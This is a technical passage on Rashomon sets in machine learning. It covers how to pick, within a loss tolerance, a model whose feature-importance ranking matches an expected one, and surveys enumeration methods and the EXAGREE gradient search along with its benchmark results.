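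Exact ranks change in jumps, so gaps like this are likely whenever D comes from a rank correlation. Smooth functions can cause them too. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x under a limit. Any fixed weight pushes x to one end of the range, where sin x either breaks the limit or stays far below it and leaves cos x large. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that even a network with two linear layers is non-convex enough for weighted sums to miss part of the front.

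Chebyshev weighting avoids this problem by minimising the larger of the two weighted objectives instead of their sum. According to *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), it can reach every point on the front. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.200 from each model's loss, multiplies the result by 35 and compares it with D. The larger of the two values is 0.8 for P, 0.6 for Q and 0.7 for R, so this method selects Q. The lender still has to find a suitable weight.

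That search can take a lot of compute, because each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a weight that made a neural network about 50% sparse. They recommend adjusting the weight during training instead, so that it rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model is inside it. In a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, this method hit the target across a wide range of settings, while none of the fixed weights they tried did.

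A stated limit is also easier to check, because we can measure whether a finished model's loss is at most 5% above the reference. In the example above, changing λ from 0.02 to 0.03 moves the lender from P to R and raises the loss by 10%, even though the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weighted sums suit soft preferences. Here accuracy is usually a requirement and agreement with the expected ranking is a preference, which favours a hard limit on the loss.

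A two-objective search needs no weights, and its evolutionary versions need no gradients, as *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out. The evolutionary versions can therefore use exact ranks. The drawbacks, according to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), are that the search usually returns many models and cannot treat one objective as more important. A lender with a firm limit can discard every model above it and choose the remaining model that best matches the expected ranking, which gives the same solution as a hard limit.

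The front shows how much a looser limit would improve the match with the expected ranking. In the example, raising the limit from 0.210 to 0.220 would raise ρ from 0.4 to 0.9. This is useful to know, but it tempts people to move the limit, so the lender should set and record the limit before looking at the front.

### Choosing the tolerance

An absolute limit works well when the loss has units that people understand. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) allowed an extra error of $200 in models of house prices that ranged from about $50,000 to $500,000. For another model, whose loss included a regularisation term and had no meaningful units, they allowed a 2% increase. Fisher and colleagues used a looser limit of 10% of the cross-validated loss, and Li and colleagues used 5% but also tried 10% and 20%.

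A percentage limit is ambiguous unless the developer states what it is a percentage of. For a model with 85% accuracy, a 5% increase in the error rate raises it from 15% to 15.75%, or 1.5 extra mistakes in 200 cases. A 5% decrease in accuracy lowers it from 85% to 80.75%, or 8.5 extra mistakes in 200 cases. A limit set as a percentage of the reference loss also shrinks as that loss does, so a 5% tolerance on a very accurate model may allow almost no additional loss.

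The choice of metric matters as much as the limit set on it. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate, so a limit on accuracy could let a useless model through. A limit on log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, can exclude such a model, but few loan officers could say what a 3% rise in log loss would mean for the business. A lender can set one limit on log loss and another on a measure it understands, such as the number of missed defaults per 1,000 loans.

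The choice of reference model can also loosen the limit. Under the additive rule that Fisher and colleagues use, any reference from the model class gives a set at least as large as the best model would give. A developer who compares candidates with a weak reference may therefore accept a larger loss than the stated tolerance suggests. Fisher and colleagues' theory assumes that the analyst fixes the reference in advance or chooses it using a separate part of the data.

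Some researchers choose the tolerance from the data. Laberge and colleagues plotted how many statements about feature importance held in every permitted model and chose a tolerance at a bend in the curve, so that a slightly larger one would not overturn many conclusions. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) suggests choosing the tolerance with held-out cases. In its example, the average accuracy of the models in the set rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. These methods suit people who want reliable explanations or good predictions from the whole set. When a lender chooses one model to match an officer's view, the tolerance allows a loss of accuracy that would affect borrowers and the lender, and a curve cannot show whether they should accept it.

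The lender should also expect the chosen model's error to be close to the limit. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that, as the sample grows, models in the Rashomon set should use up the entire error tolerance. This happens in linear regression because the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients, and most of the volume of a many-dimensional ellipsoid is near its surface. With 20 coefficients, only about one model in 1,000 uses less than half of the tolerance. Searching for a model that matches the expected ranking makes an error near the limit even more likely, because the search moves towards the limit whenever that improves the match.

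### Sampling error

A developer estimates accuracy from a limited number of cases, so a model can meet the limit by luck. If a model has accuracy a on n test cases, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 85% accuracy on 200 cases, this is 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. A tolerance of one point is less than half of that standard error. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 5,100 cases.

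Comparing the models on the same cases helps measure the difference in their accuracy, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the reference model classifies 170 of 200 applicants correctly and the candidate 168. Only the reference is right on seven applicants, and only the candidate is right on five. The candidate is one point less accurate, and the standard error of that difference is 1.7 points. The standard error would be 3.6 points if each model were tested on a separate sample of 200 applicants.

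Even so, 200 cases are too few to confirm a small tolerance. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the accuracy lost is about 3.8 points, so the lender could say with some confidence that the candidate loses no more than four points, but not that it loses no more than two. Comparing this limit with the tolerance is a better test than checking whether the two models differ significantly, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

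Fisher and colleagues derive a margin that also depends on how far a candidate differs from the reference on individual cases. If B is the largest such difference in loss, then replacing the tolerance ε with

ε′ = ε + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

gives a sample Rashomon set whose range for a model property, such as the size of a coefficient, covers the true range with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin shrinks when the candidates predict much as the reference does, for the same reason that pairing helps. But with 200 cases, a loss that counts mistakes (B = 1) and δ = 0.05, it is 19 percentage points. Fisher and colleagues found confidence intervals from bounds of this kind impractically wide and used bootstrap resampling in their applications.

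Whether an analyst should loosen or tighten the accuracy limit on the sample depends on the purpose. To argue that no acceptable model has a certain ranking, the analyst should loosen it, so that chance doesn't exclude an acceptable model. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* proves that a suitably enlarged set contains the true set of acceptable models with high probability. To choose a model for use, the analyst should tighten the limit, so that a model that passes probably also meets the intended limit on the population. The analyst should then check the chosen model on new cases, because a search through many candidates favours those that did well on the original sample by chance.

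### Attainable rankings

A limit on the loss also limits the possible rankings. Li and colleagues point out that if one feature's highest importance in the Rashomon set is below another's lowest, no permitted model can rank the first feature above the second. A stakeholder who expects the first to rank higher would need a looser limit, a different class of models or a different explainer.

Fisher and colleagues call the range from lowest to highest reliance "model class reliance". They used the records of 3,373 defendants in Florida to estimate it for models that predict the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Their reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex together and 2.78 on age, prior offences and type of charge. Across all models within the tolerance, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on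 the other three from 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges don't overlap, so no model in this class within the tolerance relied more on race and sex than on the other three. The 95% bootstrap intervals, 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, do overlap slightly, so this conclusion is less secure for defendants outside the sample.

An analyst can use a weighted sum to bound the lower end of a feature's reliance range. Let L be a model's loss and Lₛ its loss after scrambling the feature, so that the model's reliance on the feature is Lₛ/L. The analyst picks a number γ and finds m, the minimum of γL + Lₛ over the whole model class. If m is not negative, dividing by L shows that every model with L ≤ τ has a reliance of at least m/τ − γ. For example, if γ is 1, m is 0.45 and τ is 0.21, no permitted model has a reliance below 1.14. Searching over γ then tightens the bound. The gaps that make weighted sums unreliable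 for choosing a model don't invalidate the bound, because it holds even if no model reaches it. The upper end is harder to compute, and for neural networks Fisher and colleagues left computing both ends as an open problem.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give ranges for logistic regressions that predict whether a driver will accept a coupon for a coffee shop. These are the four most important features:

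| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Shop is in the driver's direction | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Every permitted model ranks the feature "never drinking coffee" first. The ranges for urgency and direction overlap, but that doesn't show whether any permitted model ranks direction above urgency. The model that relies least on urgency has a log loss about 3% above the minimum, and it still ranks urgency second, at 1.06 against 1.05 for direction.

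Dong and Rudin record the importance of every feature in each permitted model to see which combinations occur. Each model is a point with one coordinate per feature, and the points together form the variable importance cloud. An expected ranking is attainable if at least one point has its coordinates in that order. In their logistic regressions of reoffending, the cloud shows a trade-off between race and prior offences. Reliance on prior offences can be as high as 1.13, but it is between 1.025 and 1.075 in the models that rely most on race, where reliance on race is about 1.05. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to SHAP values.

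To build the cloud for logistic regression, Dong and Rudin draw random coefficients around the best model, discard those that exceed the limit, fit an ellipsoid to the rest, and draw again from a slightly larger ellipsoid until its boundary stops moving. Any ranking that appears in the sample is attainable, but the sample may miss other attainable rankings, especially when there are many features. Which rankings are attainable also depends on the model class. On the same data, decision trees formed separate clusters instead of a continuous cloud, and sex was more important than age in the trees but less important in the logistic regressions.

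The feature ranking from a single well-fitting model is a poor guide to the rankings from other well-fitting models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from the 10,000 best. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised τ to 0.89 on the diabetes dataset and 0.64 on the bank dataset.

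Laberge and colleagues compare each pair of features and keep an order only if it holds in every permitted model. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no fixed order. For linear and additive models, a formula gives the largest and smallest possible difference between two attributions, so no sampling is necessary. In their house-price example, every permitted model gave overall quality the highest importance for one expensive house, while three features that describe floor and garage area had no fixed order among themselves. A valuer could ask for either order of any two of these three features, but not for a model that ranks one of them above quality.

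Laberge and colleagues first removed one feature from each highly correlated pair, because they suspected that such pairs would make the models disagree more. If they had kept those features, fewer pairs would probably have had a fixed order. Their test treats each pair separately, so a ranking can be impossible even if the order of every pair in it is possible. For example, suppose reversing income and debt adds 0.015 to the loss, reversing age and loan size adds another 0.015, and the tolerance is 0.025. Each reversal is possible alone, but if the increases add up, making both adds 0.03, which exceeds the tolerance.

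### An example with two features

A linear model with two features shows how correlation affects which rankings the accuracy limit allows. Suppose a lender predicts how much of a loan a borrower will repay from income and payment history. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. The best model has a coefficient of 0.6 for income and 0.3 for payment history, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A credit officer expects payment history to be more important than income. For now, a feature's importance is the size of its coefficient.

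If the lender changes the coefficients by d₁ and d₂, the squared error rises by

d₁² + d₂² + 2r·d₁d₂

To reach a tie, the changes must close a gap of 0.3. The cheapest way is to lower income by 0.15 and raise payment history by 0.15, so that both coefficients are 0.45. The added error is

0.15² + 0.15² − 2r × 0.15² = 0.3²(1 − r)/2

A 5% tolerance allows the error to rise by 0.025. If the features are uncorrelated, a tie raises the error by 0.045, which is more than the tolerance allows. At r = 0.9, it adds 0.0045, less than 1% of the original error. The tie becomes possible at a correlation of about 0.44. Ranking payment history strictly ahead raises the error slightly more than a tie does.

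The uncorrelated case also shows that separate ranges for each coefficient are not enough to determine which rankings are possible. Within the tolerance, income's coefficient can range from 0.44 to 0.76 and payment history's from 0.14 to 0.46. These ranges overlap, yet no permitted model gives the two features equal coefficients, because lowering income's to 0.44 uses up the whole tolerance and leaves payment history's at 0.3.

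Coefficient size is not the only possible measure of importance, and Dong and Rudin show that it can differ from permutation importance when features are correlated. Using their formula for linear models, the cheapest tie in permutation importance costs more:

| Correlation r | Cost of a tie in coefficient size | Cost of a tie in permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.040 |
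| 0.7 | 0.0135 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |

With permutation importance, the tie comes within the tolerance only at a correlation of about 0.63. So at r = 0.5, the officer's ranking is attainable under one explainer but not the other, even though the data, model class and tolerance are the same.

At r = 0.9, the lender could rank payment history well above income instead of just tying them, with coefficients of 0.65 for payment history and 0.25 for income. The two features are then largely redundant, but the two rankings still lead to different predictions for unusual borrowers. For someone whose income is one standard deviation above average and whose payment history is one below, the best model predicts repayment 0.3 above average, and the model with tied coefficients predicts average repayment.

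When features are redundant, it is easy to find an accurate model that matches an expected ranking, so a match is weak evidence that the ranking is right. At r = 0.9, the lender could satisfy either the credit officer or a colleague who expects income to come first. A match is stronger evidence about the data when no permitted model gives the opposite order. With uncorrelated features, every permitted model in the example puts income first by coefficient size, so an officer who predicted that order would have been right about all of them. A lender that reports a high agreement score should therefore also report the lowest score it could have reached within the same accuracy limit.

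## Selecting from a pool of trained models

The simplest way to find an accurate model that matches an expected ranking is to train many models and choose among them. This needs no gradients and no changes to the training software, so it works with any kind of model and with exact ranks. The developer first fixes the expected ranking, the agreement score, the explainer and the loss limit, and divides the data into training, selection and test sets. The procedure then has five steps:

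1. Train a varied pool of models on the training set.
2. Measure each model's loss on the selection set and drop every model above the limit.
3. Rank the features of each remaining model, using the same explainer, settings and cases for all of them.
4. Choose the model with the best agreement score.
5. Measure the chosen model's loss and agreement again on the test set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

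Filtering before explaining saves time. With ten features and ten shuffles of each, permutation importance takes 100 extra rounds of predictions per model.

The filter should be a loss limit rather than a fixed number of models, since even the best few may predict poorly. Poiret and colleagues, who wanted to compare explanations rather than choose one, tried 17 kinds of model on each dataset and kept the best three. On a German credit dataset, those three had test accuracies of 50%, 60% and 65%, and their predictions were almost uncorrelated with the outcomes.

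### An invented example

In this invented example, a lender has trained five models on ten features. Model 1 has the lowest loss and is the reference model.

| Model | Loss | Loss above reference | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 2.0% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 3.75% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 4.75% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.431 | 7.75% | 0.90 |

With a 2.5% tolerance the limit is 0.410, so only models 1 and 2 pass and the lender chooses model 2. With a 5% tolerance the limit is 0.420, so the first four pass and the lender chooses model 3, which has the best agreement of the four. With a 10% tolerance all five pass and the lender chooses model 5. The lender would not choose model 4 at any tolerance, because model 3 has a lower loss and a higher ρ.

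Suppose the lender had set the tolerance at 5% and so chose model 3. On 2,000 new applicants, model 3 has a loss of 0.421, which is 4.2% higher than the reference model's 0.404, so it passes. Its ρ falls to 0.66, and this is the score to report. If model 3 had failed, the lender could not simply try model 2 on the same applicants, because the test set would then have helped to choose the model. The lender would need new data, or could fall back on the reference model.

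### Seeds, settings and automated search

The easiest way to make a pool is to train one kind of model repeatedly with different random seeds. *Rashomon in the Streets* did this for models that identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action. It trained 100 boosted-tree models, which examine one pair of objects at a time, and 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene. Within each class, it kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's validation performance. All 100 boosted-tree models passed, but only 32 of the graph networks did. At that rate, a pool of 100 acceptable graph networks would take about 360 training runs.

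The graph networks were the smaller pool, but their feature rankings varied more than those of the boosted trees. For each scene, the researchers ranked just over 40 features by SHAP and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the models' rankings agreed. Mean W was 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. Without ties, these values correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.31 and 0.04 between pairs of models, so the rankings from two acceptable graph networks agreed hardly more than two random orders would. The boosted trees agreed better on which features belonged at the top, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.6 to 0.9.

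When the researchers counted only predictions that identified the right object, W rose to 0.40 for the boosted trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because fewer models remained in each comparison and W is higher by chance when there are fewer rankings. Rankings averaged over many scenes might also agree more than these single-scene rankings. Still, a varied pool like the graph networks gives a developer more rankings to choose from, and so a greater chance that one matches the expected ranking by luck.

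Changing the hyperparameters (settings such as tree depth or learning rate) and the class of model usually adds more variety than changing seeds. Ewald and colleagues sampled 8,000 configurations for each model class and kept the models within 5% of the best one overall. On the reoffending data, they found 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 ordinary decision trees and some models from every other class. A wider search can also exclude whole classes, because it may find a better model to compare the others against. On the breast cancer and car evaluation datasets, decision trees did not perform well enough to stay in the pool.

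The records of an ordinary tuning run make a poorer pool because the tuning program searches for one best configuration and runs many of its trials close to it. Ewald and colleagues' algorithm chooses the trials that best reduce uncertainty about which configurations meet the limit. On average, it identified acceptable configurations more accurately than random sampling or standard optimisation. But neither searching over configurations nor retraining with new seeds can find near-optimal models that the training algorithm never produces.

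Automated machine learning tries many model classes and settings, which produces a pool of trained models as a by-product. Time and memory limit the pool's size. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) used only tree-based models and allowed 360 seconds per dataset, which the researchers say may have reduced the number of near-optimal models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* capped one package at 20 models because larger runs ran out of memory. It also found that packages differ in how much their models' explanations vary.

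### Listing every good decision tree

For sparse decision trees, which have few leaves, a program can list every near-optimal model. It cannot do so by trying them all, since 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees with a depth of up to four. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to produce the complete list. It gives each tree the score

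objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty per leaf. As it builds a tree, TreeFARMS works out the best objective the tree could still reach if its unfinished branches made no errors. If even that exceeds the limit, the program discards the tree and everything that could grow from it. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.210. An unfinished tree with seven leaves that already misclassifies 15% of the cases will have an objective of at least 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22, so the program can rule out all its extensions at once.

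On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and methods that refit trees on subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not near-optimal. So even if a developer retrains trees a few thousand times and none matches the expected ranking, a near-optimal tree that does may still exist.

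TreeFARMS slows down sharply as the number of features grows. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* is up to 100 times faster and lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop it at any time and keep a valid set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a still faster program, PRAXIS. PRAXIS discards a split when a quick heuristic cannot complete the tree within the limit. On a credit dataset with 30,000 cases and 225 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds and the SORTeD algorithm took 18 hours, while TreeFARMS did not finish within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory. The heuristic can discard acceptable trees, but on every dataset where the researchers could check against the complete set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of that set on average.

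Even a complete list needs filtering again, because its limit applies to the objective on the training data, which adds a penalty for each leaf to the loss. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and an error of 15%, so its objective is 0.20. A tree with two leaves and an error of 19% has an objective of 0.21, which is within a 5% tolerance even though its error is 27% higher. The developer should therefore apply the loss limit to the listed trees on the selection set.

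The number of trees also overstates how many distinct models there are to choose from. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports that many of the trees TreeFARMS lists have identical decision logic. For example, a tree that approves only applicants with a high income and a good payment history can check either condition first. Both versions make the same predictions, so they have the same permutation importance and count as one candidate.

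Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no features, so a developer has to convert income into features such as "income exceeds $50,000". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) shows that using too few cut-offs can cause a search to miss good trees and important features. Its program can list trees using every cut-off in the data. When scoring the trees, the analyst should shuffle the original income column, because shuffling each cut-off separately would divide income's importance among several features.

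### Additive models and domain knowledge

A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature. Because the curves can vary continuously, there are infinitely many near-optimal models, and no program can list them all. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the set with an ellipsoid. They divide each feature into bins and give each bin a coefficient. For fixed bins, the coefficients that meet the loss limit form a convex region, and the program fits the largest ellipsoid that lies almost entirely inside it. This took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three datasets. Deriving the ellipsoid for a coarser set of bins then took less than a thousandth of a second. A developer can draw thousands of models from the ellipsoid and score each one's feature ranking against the expected one. Refitting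 on resampled data approximated the set less well, partly because the refitted models were too similar to one another.

The ellipsoid also lets a user ask for a specific change. In a model of diabetes, the curve for blood pressure jumped suddenly at about 60. When the researchers requested a curve without the jump, no model in the approximated set had exactly that curve, so the program returned the closest one, which kept a small jump. This took about 0.002 seconds. The program chooses the model with the most similar coefficients, which may not have the most similar feature ranking, so a developer with an expected ranking would still have to score a sample of models.

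Rudin and colleagues argue that such sets solve what they call the interaction bottleneck. Normally, an expert notices a flaw in a model, an analyst reformulates the problem and trains another, and the expert finds a different flaw. If the near-optimal models are already stored, a simple loop over them finds the one that best meets a new requirement. Rudin and colleagues discuss requirements about fairness and the direction of effects, but the same loop can find the model with the highest ρ. They also show an interactive display of 1,365 near-optimal trees for predicting reoffending, which experts can browse for a tree that fits their knowledge. Finding the whole set takes much more computation than finding one model, but they report that it takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. They support their argument with examples and experience, but do not measure how often experts find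 a suitable model.

This approach also depends on whether simple models are accurate enough. On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, similar to boosted trees and a neural network. Ewald and colleagues' results on breast cancer and car evaluation data show that this doesn't hold for every dataset. Before listing thousands of trees, a developer should check that the best one meets an accuracy limit based on the best model of any class.

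### Why the best agreement score is too high

A measured ρ varies with the cases and shuffles that the explainer uses, so choosing the highest of many scores favours models whose measurement errors happened to be positive. Suppose every model in a pool has a true ρ of 0.60, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured score then depends on the size of the pool:

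| Models scored | Expected best measured ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 |

The bias is smaller when the models really differ. If their true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the standard deviation of the errors is still 0.05, about 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 80% of a model's lead over the average is real. In a pool with an average of 0.50, a winner with a measured score of 0.80 has an expected true score of 0.74. Using the same cases and shuffles for every model also helps, because shared errors raise or lower all the scores together.

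The test set corrects this bias, since it wasn't used to choose the model. Ewald and colleagues, for example, kept a third of each dataset for measuring performance and feature importance after the search. But a good test score doesn't mean that the model's explanation will still match the expected ranking after retraining, since the match may depend on the random seed. The lender should report both the chosen model's test score and the number of models it scored.

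### When to select and when to retrain

Selection is the better choice when a pool already exists, for instance from tuning, or when the developer cannot change how the models are trained. It is also better when stakeholders may revise their expectations. If a credit officer changes the expected ranking, the lender only has to recompute the agreement scores and confirm the new choice on fresh data. A lender that used an agreement penalty would have to train again. If training rewards only accuracy, no model in the pool can have learned to imitate the expected explanation.

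Selection works badly when matches are rare or training takes a lot of compute. If one in 1,000 acceptable models matches the expected ranking well enough, a random pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 acceptable models, which is impractical for most large neural networks. Adjusting a model towards the expected ranking then makes more sense, either with an agreement penalty or with the gradient search among near-optimal models that Li and colleagues propose.

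If no model in the pool matches the expected ranking, the next step depends on how the developer made the pool. If the developer enumerated every tree within a limit, retraining trees on the same features under that limit cannot help. If the developer sampled models by varying seeds or hyperparameters, a matching model may still exist, and a larger pool or a direct search may find it.

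## EXAGREE: searching near-optimal models by gradient

When no model in a pool matches the expected ranking, a developer can adjust an existing model towards it. Li and colleagues' method, EXAGREE, does this without retraining. It starts from a trained reference model and uses gradient descent to search variants of that model whose loss stays within the tolerance.

In the first stage, a sampler collects variants that meet the loss limit, and a small neural network learns to predict their feature attributions. In the second, an optimiser uses this network to find variants whose feature ranking is closer to the expected one.

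### Masks in place of models

EXAGREE describes each variant by a mask, which is a list with one number per feature. The variant multiplies each input by its number and passes the results to the unchanged reference model. A mask of all ones reproduces the reference model, and a zero makes the variant ignore that feature.

The earlier linear model has coefficients of 0.6 for income and 0.3 for payment history. A mask of (0.75, 1.5) changes both to 0.45, so the two features tie. In a linear or logistic regression, a mask can change any nonzero coefficient to any value, but it cannot change the intercept. Suppose income is scaled from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.6 and a coefficient of −2. Halving the coefficient raises the average score by 0.6, which the mask cannot offset by lowering the intercept. This shift uses up part of the variant's tolerance but has nothing to do with the ranking. Refitting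 the intercept for each mask would correct it with little computation.

In a neural network, a mask has the same effect as rescaling the weights attached to each input, so a developer can build the finished mask into the first layer. But a mask for 20 features has only 20 numbers, while the network may have thousands of weights, so masks can't produce every model the network could represent. For example, if the reference model is additive, every masked variant is too, so no mask can make the effect of income depend on debt.

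Li and colleagues state that a masked version of the reference model can replace any model in the Rashomon set. But their formal condition concerns only the loss, and two models with the same loss can make different predictions. Masks therefore cover only part of the set, and if EXAGREE finds no good match, the rest of the set may still contain one.

### Sampling masks within the tolerance

Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, set two requirements for a sampler. It must accept any reference model and any loss function, and it should return a small number of valid models with different attributions. Their sampler works roughly as follows:

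1. Start from the reference model, with a mask of all ones, and set a small target for the rise in loss.
2. Choose one feature and change its mask value until the loss has risen by the target amount.
3. Record the mask, then do the same for the other features.
4. Raise the target and repeat until the rise in loss reaches the full tolerance.

For instance, with a reference loss of 0.200 and a tolerance of 5%, the sampler might record masks on income with losses of 0.202, 0.204 and so on up to 0.210. The theory behind it uses ε-subgradients, a generalised slope that exists even where a function has no ordinary gradient.

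Two measures describe how well a sampler performs. The search efficiency ratio is the share of the models it tries that fall within the tolerance. The functional explanation range adds up, over all features, the gap between the highest and lowest attribution in the sample. If three features have attributions of 0.10 to 0.30, 0.05 to 0.15 and 0 to 0.05, the range is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. In tests on a synthetic task with quadratic equations and on five real datasets, the sampler's range was comparable to or higher than that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

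That is a large saving, but the measure treats each feature separately, and the two-feature example showed that separate ranges don't determine which orders are possible. A sample can cover every feature's range without containing the expected ranking, so the second stage has to find the right combination of changes.

### From masks to ranks

The attributions in EXAGREE are permutation importances, measured as a difference in loss rather than a ratio. Computing them for one mask takes many rounds of predictions, which is too slow to repeat at every optimisation step. Li and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the attributions from a mask, using the sampled masks and their true attributions as training data. The network has one input and one output per feature and two hidden layers of 100 units, and it is trained to minimise squared error.

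The small network also provides a gradient, which shows how a small change in the mask would change each attribution. The developer needs the small network for this if the reference model is a set of boosted trees or can only be queried. If the reference model is a neural network, the developer could compute the gradient directly, because with fixed shuffles the permutation importance changes smoothly with the mask. That would be slower but would avoid the small network's prediction error.

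The network's prediction errors could matter because the sampler changes one feature at a time, while matching a ranking usually requires changing several. If the sample contains few combinations of changes, the network has to extrapolate. Li and colleagues call the network's accuracy crucial and recompute the true attributions at the end. This makes the final score correct, but poor predictions can still lead the search to the wrong masks.

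A differentiable sorting network then converts the predicted attributions into soft ranks, so the optimiser can calculate how each mask value affects Spearman's correlation with the expected ranking.

### Optimising 50 masks at once

EXAGREE optimises 50 masks in parallel, partly because different rankings can have the same ρ. It compares the reference model's ranking with the expected one and concentrates the starting masks on the most important features and on those that need to move. At each step it checks which masks are still within the tolerance and updates only those. It also keeps a record of valid masks. The optimiser minimises

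−ρ + sign term + 0.1 × sparsity term + 0.1 × diversity term

where ρ is the correlation between the soft ranks and the expected ranking. When the search ends, the program computes the true attributions of the saved masks and chooses among them. As with any selection from a pool, the developer should then measure the chosen model's loss and ρ again on new cases.

The sign term is the mean squared difference between the signs of the attributions and the expected signs, so each wrong sign adds 4 before averaging. But permutation importance does not show direction. Higher income may lower the risk of default and higher debt may raise it, yet scrambling either one makes the predictions worse, so both importances are positive. The sign function is also flat everywhere except at zero, so the term as written gives the optimiser no gradient. On a synthetic dataset, the model selected from a logistic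 regression ranked its top five features as expected, but only two had the expected sign. A stakeholder who cares about direction needs a different explainer to check it.

The sparsity and diversity terms are supposed to vary the values within and between masks. Both average the size of the mask values, but the paper is inconsistent about their sign. The formulas have a minus sign, which rewards large mask values, while the pseudocode omits it, which penalises them. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to try both versions.

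The paper also defines the tolerance in two ways. It is a percentage increase in the loss in the definition of the Rashomon set, but a fixed amount added to the loss in the condition for masks. If the reference loss is 0.40, a tolerance of 0.05 sets the limit at 0.42 under the first rule and 0.45 under the second. Li and colleagues describe the limit in their experiments as a drop in performance of at most 5%, which fits the percentage rule.

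### How Li and colleagues tested it

The experiments use six datasets from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explainers. One is synthetic and the others concern income, reoffending and credit. The datasets range from 1,000 cases in German Credit to 102,209 in Give Me Some Credit, and have between 7 and 23 features. OpenXAI supplies a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network for each. Li and colleagues set the tolerance at 5% of the log loss and averaged the results over five random seeds.

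No stakeholder supplied a ranking. The expected ranking was the order of the logistic regression's weights, by absolute size, which makes the tests easy to reproduce. There were three kinds of test:

- **Black-box:** the reference model is the neural network, and EXAGREE looks for a variant whose ranking matches the logistic regression's weights.
- **White-box:** the reference model is the logistic regression itself, so the expected ranking is the order of its own weights.
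- **Random preferences:** the reference model is the logistic regression, and the expected ranking is random.

In the black-box test, the baselines were a random ranking, SHAP and permutation importance on the original network, and a decision tree fitted to the same data. The scores are ρ against the expected ranking. The last column is the selected model's score minus that of permutation importance on the original network.

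| Dataset | Random | SHAP | Decision tree | Permutation importance, original network | Selected model | Reported average gain | Gain with the same explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | −0.09 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.79 | −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
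| German Credit | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| HELOC | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The white-box test had the same baselines except for the decision tree.

| Dataset | Random | SHAP | Permutation importance, original regression | Selected model | Reported average gain | Gain with the same explainer |
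|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
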